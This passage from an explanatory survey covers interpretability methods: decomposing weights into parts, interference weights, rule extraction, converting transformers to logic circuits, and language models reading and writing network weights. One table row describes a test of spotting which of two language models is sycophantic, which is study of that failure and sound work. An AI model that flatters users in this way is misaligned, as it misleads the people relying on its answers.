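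They tested this activation-supported method on one matrix from each of three models. For the interpretability score below, they showed a language model four examples on which a part was active and one from another part, and asked it to find the odd one out, where guessing would score 0.20. For the editing score, they removed the parts that most affected a chosen feature and measured how well the effect was confined to that feature, compared with removing random parts.

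| Model | Interpretability, activation-supported | Interpretability, VPD | Editing, activation-supported | Editing, VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 | 3.1 times random | 0.9 times random |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 | 2.7 times random | 0.5 times random |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 | 6.7 times random | 0.9 times random |

VPD did little or no better than chance on the two larger models. But a type of transcoder that Cao and colleagues treat as a special case of their method scored 0.60 for interpretability on Qwen-3-8B. Tying parts to features may therefore matter more than the details of the new method. Cao and colleagues also dropped two requirements, that the parts add up to the weights and that unneeded parts be removable in any combination, because these had mixed or negative effects on the scores. Their parts were easier to label and edit than VPD's in these tests,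 but have not had to pass the test that the six-part explanation of "her" failed.

In a separate experiment, Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts. They looked for the known circuit that completes sentences such as the one about Mary and John, and found parts that detect repeated names. They traced these parts to a later head that helps the model avoid the repeated name. Removing one query part and one key part from that head's weights largely suppressed the attention pattern it relies on.

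### Connections that do no useful work

Once the parts are labelled, researchers still have to work out how they connect. If an earlier part writes U and a later one reads V, multiplying the matching numbers in U and V and adding the results gives the strength of their direct connection. Researchers call this a virtual weight because the model does not store it as a separate number. A large virtual weight is not necessarily a step in the model's reasoning.

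Some large virtual weights arise only because the residual stream has limited space. In a stream with only two channels, the token "IN" might write (3, 4). If the output "E" reads (0, 1) and the output "utions" reads (0.6, 0.8), their connections to "IN" have strengths of 4 and 5. "utions" may read in that direction for some other purpose, but it gets a strong connection to "IN" as well. Connections like this, which are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, are called interference weights.

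The tokens in this example come from a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, which Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied at Anthropic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN", yet the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other routes through the model outweigh this effect.

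They measured each virtual weight in two ways:

- Effectiveness estimates how much removing the weight would change the model's predicted probabilities, in either direction.
- Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when they remove the weight. It is negative for a harmful weight.

For a weight that feeds a single output token, the effectiveness is the average of ½a²p(1 − p), where a is the amount the weight adds to the token's score and p is the token's probability. Adding 5 to a token with a probability of one in a million gives about 0.0000125. Adding 1 to a token with a probability of one half gives 0.125, which is 10,000 times as much. A large weight can have almost no effect if its output token is never a plausible next token.

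Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and "E" up to second place. Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful. Size alone was an unreliable guide. It worked well for a feature that responds to Chinese text, but for one that responds to the ends of French words, the largest weights pointed to Arabic script.

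Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Unfortunately, the remaining list is still long, because writing out every virtual weight had expanded the model from 2.9 million numbers to about 331 million. Roughly half of a random sample of these weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights for a one-layer model. They expect similar interference between the parts that parameter decomposition finds, and think that a better choice of units would help more than a better way of filtering the weights.

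### Where the logic gates would be

A rank-one part cannot be a logic gate, because it only multiplies and adds. If a model combines its parts in something like an AND, it has to do so where they interact, in an attention head or a neuron.

Attention comes closest to a logic circuit. In the 67-million-parameter model, one query part responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", and one key part responds to "it". The attention score includes the product of their activations, so together they detect "it" followed by a linking verb. This resembles the A × B units that Oskin built into a language model, but it is a loose AND, because the activations are not limited to 0 and 1 and the pair also responds when "it" is in an unrelated earlier sentence.

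In a feed-forward layer, the parts of the first matrix feed neurons, and the parts of the second matrix read from those neurons. Suppose two parts send the values a and b to a ReLU neuron. With a bias of −1 the neuron is the ReLU form of AND. With no bias it simply adds a and b. To trace the pronoun and the bracket, Bushnaq and colleagues scored each connection by multiplying the earlier part's activation by its importance and by the slope of the later part's response. Assume that both parts have an importance of 1 and a later part reads the neuron directly:

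| Neuron | Output when a = b = 1 | Score for a | Score for b | Output if we remove a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a + b − 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(a + b) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scores are identical, although one neuron needs both inputs and the other doesn't. A diagram of such scores shows which parts influence which, but not the rule for combining those influences. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they have not yet explained the network's computation, and that nobody could calculate its output from their diagrams alone.

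The rules could be very complicated, since a single neuron may receive values from many parts, and each part of the second matrix reads from many neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues have some reason to expect simpler rules. If two unrelated mechanisms shared neurons and disturbed each other, the model would make mistakes, so training should keep them apart. As a first check, they measured how often two parts strongly affect the same neurons at the same time. In the first layer, most pairs scored low. Many of the high-scoring pairs were parts that the researchers had already grouped together, or included one of a few parts that interact with almost everything. The second layer had many more interactions, possibly because the decomposition had gone wrong there. The measure is crude, and it doesn't show what neurons compute when several parts affect them, or whether the result affects the model's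 output.

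## Can a trained network be replaced by a logic circuit?

Splitting a language model's weights into simple parts has not yet revealed what logic its neurons compute. Rule extraction records what a trained network does on many inputs, without analyzing its weights, and fits logical rules that do the same. The rules form a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network and can replace it. The compilers that translate threshold units into circuits produce an exact replacement, but only for small networks.

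### Querying a network or looking inside it

Researchers usually sort these methods by how much of the network they use. Pedagogical methods use only its inputs and outputs, decompositional methods fit rules to its units or layers, and eclectic methods combine the two.

In 1995, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, which only queries the network. It builds a decision tree whose tests are M-of-N rules. To choose a test, it generates new inputs that would reach that point in the tree and labels them by running the network. Each choice rests on at least 1,000 examples, whereas an ordinary tree learner runs short of data near the bottom of the tree. TREPAN decides which branch to extend next by calculating

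share of inputs that reach the branch × (1 − agreement with the network there)

A branch that 30% of inputs reach, with 90% agreement, scores 0.03, so TREPAN extends it before a branch that 5% of inputs reach, with 60% agreement, which scores 0.02.

Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 tests and tried them on four tasks.

| Task | Accuracy, network | Accuracy, tree learned from the data | Accuracy, TREPAN | Agreement, TREPAN and network |
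|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA that starts the copying of a gene) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. On the promoter data, the tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of examples. A piece of DNA either is a promoter or isn't, so exactly one of them was right each time they disagreed. The accuracies imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on about 5.7% of all examples. Those cases raise the tree's accuracy but make it a less faithful description of the network.

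TREPAN would work equally well on any system that assigns labels, so its trees reveal nothing about a network's weights beyond their effect on the output. Query-only methods are still in use. Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, in *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), extracted 14 rules from a network that diagnoses breast cancer. They note that the rules matched their surrogate tree exactly, but that the tree only approximated the network. By testing which rules mattered, they reduced the set to four and raised its accuracy from 89% to 92%, compared with 94% for the network. The higher accuracy does not necessarily mean that the rules match the network more closely.

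DeepRED is a decompositional method, which Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED*, published in 2016. It works backwards through the layers:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record the activations.
2. Learn a decision tree that predicts the output from the last hidden layer. This gives rules such as "if h₂ > 0.5 and h₁ ≤ 0.6, the class is 1".
3. For each condition in those rules, such as h₂ > 0.5, learn another tree that predicts it from the layer before.
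4. Continue to the inputs, then substitute each layer's rules into the next and delete any that are contradictory or redundant.

Looking inside the network helped most with one that Zilke and colleagues had built by hand to compute whether an odd number of its eight inputs are true. They gave DeepRED 150 of the 256 possible inputs, and its rules matched the network on all the others. A tree learned only from the network's outputs did no better than guessing on new inputs. DeepRED needed fewer examples because each unit computes a simpler function than the whole network does. With four inputs, the examples 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 would be enough, since they include every combination of the first two bits and of the last two.

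The final rules for eight inputs were much less readable than the network. There were 128 rules, each with eight conditions, although seven XOR gates can compute the same function. Most of the length came from the fourth step, which removed the intermediate results that kept the network simple.

DeepRED also scaled badly. Of 141 runs on five small networks, 46% exceeded the limit of 10 gigabytes of memory or 24 hours. A later version, REM-D, merges rules while extracting them, and *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes its rules as smaller and more faithful to the network's outputs. However, *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) states that the running time of both methods grows exponentially with the network's depth and the training set's size.

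One way to handle a bigger network is to explain only part of it. In *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025) used cutoffs to turn the activations of important neurons near the output of ResNet, a large image classifier, into true-or-false conditions, then learned rules over those conditions. To name a condition, they looked for image regions whose removal made it false. One rule classifies an image as a dog if it has parts such as a nose, legs and ears. The rule describes the final decision but not how the earlier layers detect a nose.

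### An exact circuit with a different structure

Even a replacement that is right on every input may be organized differently from the network. Suppose a network has two ReLU neurons and outputs "yes" when

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) > 1

where x₁ and x₂ can be any numbers. The left side equals the largest of 0, x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂, so the condition is the same as

(x₁ > 1) OR (x₂ > 1) OR (x₁ + x₂ > 1)

If the second neuron had an output weight of −1, the condition would become (x₁ > 1) AND (x₁ − x₂ > 1). We can rewrite the yes-or-no decision of any ReLU network as ANDs and ORs of linear tests.

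These circuits agree with the network everywhere, but their parts do not correspond to its neurons. The OR circuit has three tests for two neurons, and no neuron in the network computes x₁ + x₂. With 20 neurons of the same kind, the OR circuit could need more than a million tests. Other networks have much shorter circuits, which can usefully summarize a decision even though they don't describe how the layers reach it.

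### From hidden states to a program

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole path from a trained network to a Python program. Their method, MIPS, applies to recurrent networks, whose memory is a list of numbers called the hidden state. It has four steps:

1. Search for the smallest network that does the task perfectly.
2. Simplify its weights without making it less accurate.
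3. Group its hidden states into clusters, and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. Find the shortest formulas that update the labels and give the outputs, and write them as a program.

The second step is possible because different weights can compute the same function. In some of these networks, the hidden state can use any coordinates as long as the other weights compensate. Training starts from random weights, so the coordinates it produces are arbitrary. MIPS switches to standard coordinates and then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

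In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. The output bit is 1 if an odd number of the two new digits and the old carry are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. Primozic had expected to find this kind of adder in a network that received all the digits at once, but found a different mechanism.

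MIPS tries every possible way of labeling the clusters with bits and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Four clusters can be labeled in 24 ways, eight in 40,320, and sixteen in about 21 trillion, so the method can handle only a few bits of memory.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already discarded any task that the networks could not learn perfectly, so in the other 30 cases MIPS failed to translate a network that worked. Each variable in a successful program corresponds to clusters of hidden states, so the program describes what the network stores from one step to the next, as well as matching its outputs. The program is weaker evidence of how the neurons update this stored information, because MIPS picks the shortest correct formula whether or not the neurons compute it.

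### Turning a transformer into truth tables

Li, Fan and colleagues converted entire transformers into logic in *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (November 2026). They started with two language models, DistilGPT2 and the first six blocks of BERT-base, and trained them further to classify text. Both models have six blocks, each an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. DistilGPT2 has about 82 million parameters, and the shortened BERT-base has about 67 million. The main task was to label tweets with one of four emotions.

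The circuit works with predicates, which are true-or-false statements about a token, such as "this token is in state 12". Before each block, the readout token, whose activations the model uses to choose a label, is in one of 16 states, and every other token is in one of 64. Each state stands for a cluster of activations, so it keeps only a little of the information in them.

Truth tables then determine what happens to the states. As a made-up example, let A mean that a tweet contains "cry", B that it contains "not", and C that it contains a laughing emoji. The output is 1 if the network classifies the tweet as sad.

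| A | B | C | Network's output in the data | A AND NOT B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Never occurs | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Never occurs | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Never occurs | 0 |

The three combinations that never occur are don't-care rows, for which any output is acceptable. If we required a 0 in all three, the shortest formula would be A AND NOT B AND NOT C. Because we can choose these outputs freely, A AND NOT B is enough. But this formula also gives "sad" for someone crying with laughter, regardless of what the network would output for such a tweet.

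Li and colleagues minimize small tables exactly. A token's next state depends on too many predicates for exact minimization, so a program learns approximate rules with up to six conditions each. In the main experiments, the program keeps rules that are correct for at least 70% or 80% of the training cases they cover, depending on the task and model.

The conversion starts at the output:

1. Group the readout token's final activations into states that separate the classes.
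2. Define the states before the last block by what the circuit above needs to distinguish.
3. Fit tables and rules that reproduce the block's effect on these states when the original network runs.
4. Repeat this for each earlier block, ending with a table that gives every input token its first state.
5. Run the complete circuit and refit its rules to the states that it produces itself.

The fifth step is necessary because a mistake in one block can give the next block a combination of states that never occurred in the original network. In the last block, each true predicate about the readout token adds a whole-number vote for or against each emotion, and the emotion with the highest total wins.

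### How attention becomes a table

A table can easily replace multiplication by a fixed weight. Attention is harder because it multiplies a query by a key, and both depend on the text. Li and colleagues solve this by limiting every head to 16 query codes and 16 key codes, with a token's state determining one of each. A 16-by-16 table gives a whole-number score for each pair, so a lookup replaces the multiplication. Other tables adjust the score for the key's word and position.

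The circuit then selects tokens in one of two ways. Order selection keeps every token whose score is within 3 points of the best. If four tokens score 9, 7, 5 and 2, it keeps the first two. Rule selection applies a learned rule to the codes and positions instead of using scores. One such rule is "select the previous token if the query code is 4 and its key code is 11".

Both forms are cruder than ordinary attention, which gives each token a share. Order selection treats tokens at the two ends of a 3-point range alike, although ordinary attention would give one about 4.5 times as much as the other. Later predicates record only whether a head selected at least one or at least two tokens with a given state or from a given group of words.

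### Accuracy and agreement

The table shows the results on test tweets, averaged over five conversions of each model. The bag of words is a simple comparison model that adds up a weight for each word and ignores word order.

| | DistilGPT2, accuracy | DistilGPT2, agreement | BERT, accuracy | BERT, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 74.7% | 100% | 80.0% | 100% |
| Circuit, order selection | 67.7% | 71.0% | 71.1% | 75.2% |
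| Circuit, rule selection | 56.4% | 58.2% | 61.8% | 63.3% |
| Bag of words | 64.0% | 65.3% | 63.8% | 68.7% |

With order selection, the circuits beat the bag of words but lose much of the networks' ability. With rule selection, they do worse than the bag of words on both measures. On four other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, the circuits with order selection averaged 70.6% accuracy for DistilGPT2 and 70.9% for BERT. The bags of words averaged 68.6% and 68.4% respectively, and the original networks about 80%.

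Researchers can also convert only the top few blocks and leave the rest of the network as it was. For BERT with order selection, the averages over all five tasks were:

| Blocks converted | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.9% | 100% |
| 1 | 78.5% | 91.6% |
| 2 | 77.0% | 87.8% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 72.1% | 78.8% |
| 5 | 71.6% | 77.6% |
| 6 | 70.9% | 76.1% |

A converted network can be about as accurate as the original and still give different answers. When Li and colleagues converted only the top block of DistilGPT2, accuracy on tweets rose from 74.7% to 75.9%, but the converted model gave a different answer from the original on about one tweet in ten.

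Li and colleagues prove that the complete circuit's error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of its blocks and its final vote, each measured on the original network's states. If the six blocks and the vote each failed on 5% of tweets, for example, the circuit would be wrong on at most 35%. The proof doesn't guarantee that any of these error rates is small.

Li and colleagues estimate that one of these circuits could classify a text in 1.1 to 2.0 microseconds on a programmable chip, 180 to 420 times faster than the network runs on a graphics chip. That speed is a good reason to use such a circuit even if it explains little about the network.

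### Does the circuit explain the network?

A person can trace any decision of the circuit exactly. For a tweet that reads "So exhausted I could cry", followed by a crying emoji, the DistilGPT2 circuit with order selection chose sadness over joy by 495 votes. Sixty-one predicates were true. The three that did most to favour sadness over joy were:

| One head selected a token that | Votes for sadness | Votes for joy |
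|---|---|---|
| Shares a word group with "exhausted", "feel" and "alone" | +75 | −19 |
| Shares a word group with "cry", "bad" and "lack" | +37 | −50 |
| Is in a state that also covers "heart", "miss" and "lost" | +79 | −3 |

Together they account for 263 of the 495 votes, so fully explaining the margin requires many weaker predicates. Because the head selected every token in this short tweet, the first two predicates only indicate that the tweet contains a word from a certain group, which a bag of words can do almost as well.

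The whole circuit is much harder to read than this one decision. It contains about 228,000 literals (predicates or their negations), nearly all of them in the attention tables. The rules that move tokens between states contain only 1,436 literals, but the final vote uses another 2,262 predicates.

Someone can know exactly how the circuit works without knowing how the network works. The circuit and DistilGPT2 disagree on 29% of test tweets, and for those tweets the circuit's rules explain an answer that the network didn't give. Agreement falls to 62.3% on tweets from other datasets. Don't-care rows create this risk because the training data never determined the circuit's output for unfamiliar combinations, though the approximate rules may also contribute to the drop.

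Li and colleagues also fitted the circuit only to training examples that the network classified correctly, reasoning that a small circuit shouldn't use its limited capacity to copy mistakes. In one comparison, leaving out the mistakes raised the DistilGPT2 circuit's accuracy from 66.4% to 68.3% but lowered its agreement with the network from 72.0% to 71.0%. The drop is small, but the circuit is supposed to explain the network, and someone investigating the network would often be most interested in its mistakes. DistilGPT2 misclassified a quarter of the test tweets.

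The circuit's blocks are fitted to the network's activations and can replace the original blocks one at a time, which is some evidence that the circuit follows the network's internal steps. But the tokens' states keep only the distinctions that help with the chosen task, and the final refitting adapts the rules to the circuit's own errors. Interchange interventions on the states could test the match more directly.

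Li and colleagues argue that looking at activations is the only sensible approach. In their view, a single weight means nothing by itself and a network spreads its work over millions of weights, so people should read how each layer transforms its features. Evidence from ordinary dense models mostly supports their claim about single weights, since Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could reliably describe very few. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had more success with sparse models, and Bushnaq and colleagues could edit a rank-one part by hand. Weights can therefore be meaningful in groups, or in networks with few connections, even if most individual weights in a dense model are not.

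### ANDs and ORs between inputs

Another kind of surrogate explains one input at a time. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) choose about ten words in a text, or ten patches of an image, and run the network with every possible subset of them hidden. They describe the output as a sum of interactions. An AND interaction adds its effect if all the words or patches in its set are visible, and an OR interaction adds its effect if at least one is.

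Suppose a network's score for "this review is positive" is 0 when both words of "not good" are hidden, 2 when only "good" is visible, −0.5 when only "not" is visible, and −2 when both are. The two words have effects of 2 and −0.5 by themselves, so the AND of both must have an effect of

−2 − 2 + 0.5 = −3.5

Ten words have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 visible subsets, with one possible AND for each. Adjusting the effects of these ANDs can reproduce any list of 1,024 outputs, even random numbers, so a perfect match is not evidence that a network uses logic. But a few interactions are nearly enough to reproduce a trained network's outputs. Depending on the model, an average of 10 to 79 interactions per input had a noticeable effect on the output. The 100 largest explained 99.7% of the variation in the outputs. These results held for image classifiers, a classifier of 3D shapes, and language models with up to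 14 billion parameters.

Zhang and colleagues connect this sparsity to two conditions. The network's average confidence must rise, and rise smoothly, as more of the input becomes visible. From these conditions they derive a limit on the number of noticeable interactions. The limit also depends on how much positive and negative effects cancel out, which they measured rather than derived. Many interactions also recur across inputs. For a network that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces, a list of 100 interactions covered 83% of the noticeable ones in a typical image.

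The logic is simple partly because each description covers only masked versions of a single input. Another text needs a new set of interactions. More than one description can also fit the same outputs. For example, an OR of two words with an effect of 1 gives the same outputs as an effect of 1 for each word and −1 for their AND. The method prefers the description with the smaller total size of effects, without checking which one the network's neurons resemble.

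Zhang and colleagues say that the whole network, rather than particular neurons, encodes these interactions, and that the explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function". A more basic limit for reading weights is that the method describes two networks with the same interactions if they give the same outputs on all the masked inputs, however different their weights are.

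## Can language models read weights for us?

Reading a network's weights has usually required either a lot of manual work or a program designed for one kind of network. In November 2026, researchers began giving the job to general-purpose language models. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, an MIT blog post dated 2 November, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell what small networks did from their weights, repair a failing network, and write working ones from scratch. In what they call weight-space programming, the language model reasons about what each part of a network computes, or should compute, and sets the weights accordingly, without gradient descent.

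### Raw weights, code and test runs

The experiments gave Astra different amounts of access. In the strictest ones, the prompt listed the weights as text and Astra had to answer in a single reply with no tools. In others, Astra could write Python code to analyse the weights, and sometimes also run the network a limited number of times. Honnibal objects that the post's summary doesn't distinguish between these levels of access, and sorts the experiments by level (*The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, 2026). The table shows the experiments that started from an existing network.

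| Task | Parameters | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | Raw weights | 4 of 4 correct |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | Raw weights | 3 of 3 correct |
| Repair a controller for a simulated car | 172,000 | Raw weights and a recording of one failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Name a text model's language and find the attention heads that copy earlier text | 7.2 million | Code | 3 of 3 correct |
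| Spot which of two language models is sycophantic | 270 million | Code | Failed |
| The same, with attention patterns visible | 270 million | Code and runs | 3 of 3 correct |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics | 800 million | Code and runs | Test score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |
| Improve Gemma 3 at mathematics | 270 million | Code and runs | Failed |

Only the first three rows test whether a language model can read weights as text. When the model can use code, it works much as a human researcher would. If it can run the network, it can also find an answer by trial and error.

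The results also vary in strength. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) notes that the copying heads Astra identified from the weights exactly matched the measured ones in all three text models. That is better evidence than the language guesses, which were right but had stated confidences of only 48–62%. Three correct choices between a sycophantic model and a normal one would happen by chance one time in eight.

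A few correct answers can make a language model seem better at reading weights than it is. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, gave three of the game networks to a much smaller language model, and it named all three games. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, ran the same model 33 times on each of the four games. It was right in 50 of 132 runs, compared with 17 of 116 when they shuffled the weights, so it got some information from the weights but was usually wrong.

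### What labelled inputs give away

The game networks receive a 10-by-10 grid through separate sets of inputs, which the prompt labels as the agent, moving objects, reward targets and so on. During training, an input that is always 0 has no effect on the output, so its weights stay close to their small starting values. Large weights therefore mark the places where each kind of object appeared. If the agent's large weights all lie along the bottom row, the agent is probably a paddle and the game is probably Breakout.

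In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) produced this map with three lines of Python. For each grid cell and kind of object, the code squares the 32 weights that leave the input, adds the squares and takes the square root of the sum. Goedecke argues that a person could recognize most of the games from the result.

Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, confirmed that Astra uses the weights. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts, but did no better than chance after the researchers shuffled the values within each weight matrix. To test how much the models could identify beyond the layout, the researchers trained networks on three games not in the original experiment and asked Astra about each one three times.

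| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole | The nine holes, and the name of the game every time | The agent hits a mole by choosing "do nothing", not by stepping on it |
| An asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it | The goal on the bottom row and the need to dodge | The ship fires the hazards |
| A shooter moves along the middle row | The agent stays on that row | In two of three attempts, "up" and "down" fire shots |

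An earlier Whac-A-Mole network with much less training used only six of the nine holes. Astra found exactly those six, so it wasn't simply recalling the game, but it called the game a treasure hunt. The first layer shows where things are, while the rules depend more on how the network combines its inputs.

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the raw weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, without the names of the classes or the dataset. One classifier labeled CIFAR-10 photographs, with outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 for vehicles and the other six for animals. Claude identified the dataset and found the split between vehicles and animals in the signs of the output weights.

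Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. The model still grouped those four outputs together, but named them according to CIFAR-10's usual order. For example, it called output 2 "bird" when it was now "airplane". When Ahmed shuffled all the weights, the model's best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. It also mistook an accurate classifier of satellite images for one trained on CIFAR-10's animals. In these tests the model grouped the outputs using the weights, but named them from familiarity with a famous dataset. Ahmed ran most of the tests only once and did not test Astra.

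### Weights written for a purpose

When a language model writes a network, it has a purpose for each weight, as McCulloch and Pitts had for each connection. Astra wrote a Breakout network in one reply, with no tools, starting from weights of zero. It scored 517, compared with 25 for a network that Takehi and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, though Goworek and colleagues suspect that the trained network was a weak comparison. Goworek and colleagues got scores of 514, 550 and 307 in three attempts. They also asked for networks for mirrored and upside-down versions of the game that exist nowhere else. Those networks averaged 515, while the network for the normal game scored almost nothing on the altered versions, so Astra had not copied a network from memory.

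Only 815 of the original network's 20,486 weights are nonzero. Many are in the hundreds, which makes the units act like on/off switches. Goworek and colleagues gave the weights and the rules of the game to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in separate sessions, and asked them to translate the network into Python without running it. Both produced the same account:

1. Two units track which way the ball is moving.
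2. Four units predict the column where it will land.
3. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column.

Nothing in the network responds to the bricks. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The account also matches the design Astra described when it wrote the weights. This is strong evidence for the reading, but the network, much like a compiled one, began as a program.

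Few tasks that need a neural network have such a program behind them. Astra's networks for recognizing handwritten digits averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and ordinary training gives 97%.

In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Oksanen (2026) tested written weights on a real machine. The controller has 253 parameters. Every 0.05 seconds it receives the wheel angle, its recent commands and the path ahead, and sets how fast to steer the wheels. It had been trained for a simulated tractor that starts to respond after 0.2 seconds, but the target tractor takes 0.45 seconds and then turns its wheels more slowly.

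Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable received the equations of motion, the meaning of every input and output, and a prompt that framed the problem in terms of control theory. They could not run code but could request 25 simulated test drives. Both repaired the trained controller and wrote a working one from scratch. An evolutionary search with the same number of test drives found no working controller from scratch. Gradient descent was more accurate but needed far more simulation. On the real tractor, all the language models' controllers steered without anyone having to intervene, with errors of the same order as those of a standard steering rule.

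Oksanen also checked the models' descriptions of the weights. For small deviations, the controller and tractor behave almost linearly, so one can calculate exactly how strongly the steering reacts to each kind of error. The rules the models described matched these calculations. This supports their reading of the weights for normal driving, but not for large errors, where the network's tanh units flatten out. The repairs are weaker evidence that the models can read weights, because one model edited the trained network while the other replaced it. Each combination of model and starting network also had only one session.

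### Hundreds of small networks

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, built a much larger test, WEBench, with 210 tasks such as finding a network's largest possible output, repairing a damaged classifier, or merging two networks into one. Most tasks come with several networks, for a total of 1,461 scored instances. The networks are small, so their size can't explain a failure. Astra could write analysis code and run a network at most 50 times, but was not allowed to train anything or fit an answer to a network's outputs.

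It passed 1,218 instances, or 83%. The next table divides them by what determines the correct answer.

| Kind of task | Weights alone | Weights and stated statistical assumptions | Behaviour on unseen data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a property of a network | 40 of 40 | 20 of 20 | 65 of 126 |
| Diagnose a fault | 9 of 9 | 99 of 112 | – |
| Verify a claim | 15 of 15 | – | 32 of 57 |
| Create or change a network | 384 of 384 | 137 of 139 | 417 of 559 |
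| All | 448 of 448 | 256 of 271 | 514 of 742 |

The researchers counted a miss as a failure only if they had shown that a permitted method could solve that instance. Counting the other 149 misses as failures would lower the overall pass rate to 76%.

Astra passed every instance in which a program, rather than training, had set the weights. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved learned weights. In the other two, it had to write a photo classifier from only the names of the classes. In 228 of the failures, the answer also depended on photographs or other data that Astra never saw. When the weights were learned, Astra failed 31% of the time if the answer depended on unseen data and 6% of the time if it didn't. The benchmark can't fully separate the effects of learned weights and unseen data, because every task that supplied weights and depended on unseen data used learned weights.

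### A counter that a person can check

One task uses a network of 23 ReLU units that runs in steps without any input. Astra had to find exactly how many steps each of four outputs takes to repeat. The answer can exceed ten trillion, but each permitted run covers only 1,024 steps.

The network contains counters made from pairs of units. As an illustration, these two units count to three:

next u = ReLU(u − 3c + 1)

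next c = ReLU(u − 3c − 1)

| Step | u | c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

Here u is the count, and c is a carry signal that resets it. The weight of −3 on c gives the length of the cycle. A different scaling of the units would hide that number, so Astra first rescaled the network to make all its weights whole numbers.

Other units are AND gates that detect when two counters reach chosen positions at the same step. Suppose one signal comes at steps 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21, and another at steps 3, 9, 15 and 21. They coincide at steps 9 and 21, and every 12 steps after that, because 12 is the least common multiple of 4 and 6. If the second signal came only at even steps, the two would never coincide. In general, two signals that start at steps a and b and repeat every m and n steps coincide only if the greatest common divisor of m and n divides a − b,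 by the Chinese remainder theorem. If it does, the number of steps between coincidences is the least common multiple of m and n.

In one of the networks, two counters have cycles of 152 and 428 steps. Their least common multiple is 152 × 107 = 428 × 38 = 16,264. Each time they coincide, they advance a chain of four counters with cycles of 488, 234, 66 and 220, so the last output repeats after

16,264 × 488 × 234 × 66 × 220 = 26,966,815,349,760 steps

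Watching one full cycle would take about ten months at a million steps a second. Astra passed all 20 instances of this task without running a network. In its solution, Astra identified the network's parts, described how they interact and predicted behaviour that no permitted run could show. The network had these parts because the researchers had built it out of counters.

### Unchecked assumptions about learned weights

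With learned weights, Astra often relied on a plausible rule without testing it. In one task, it had to rewrite the last layer of a classifier for 20 cat and dog breeds so that each new class combined two similar breeds. It failed in all ten instances, each time using the average of the two breeds' weights or something close to it.

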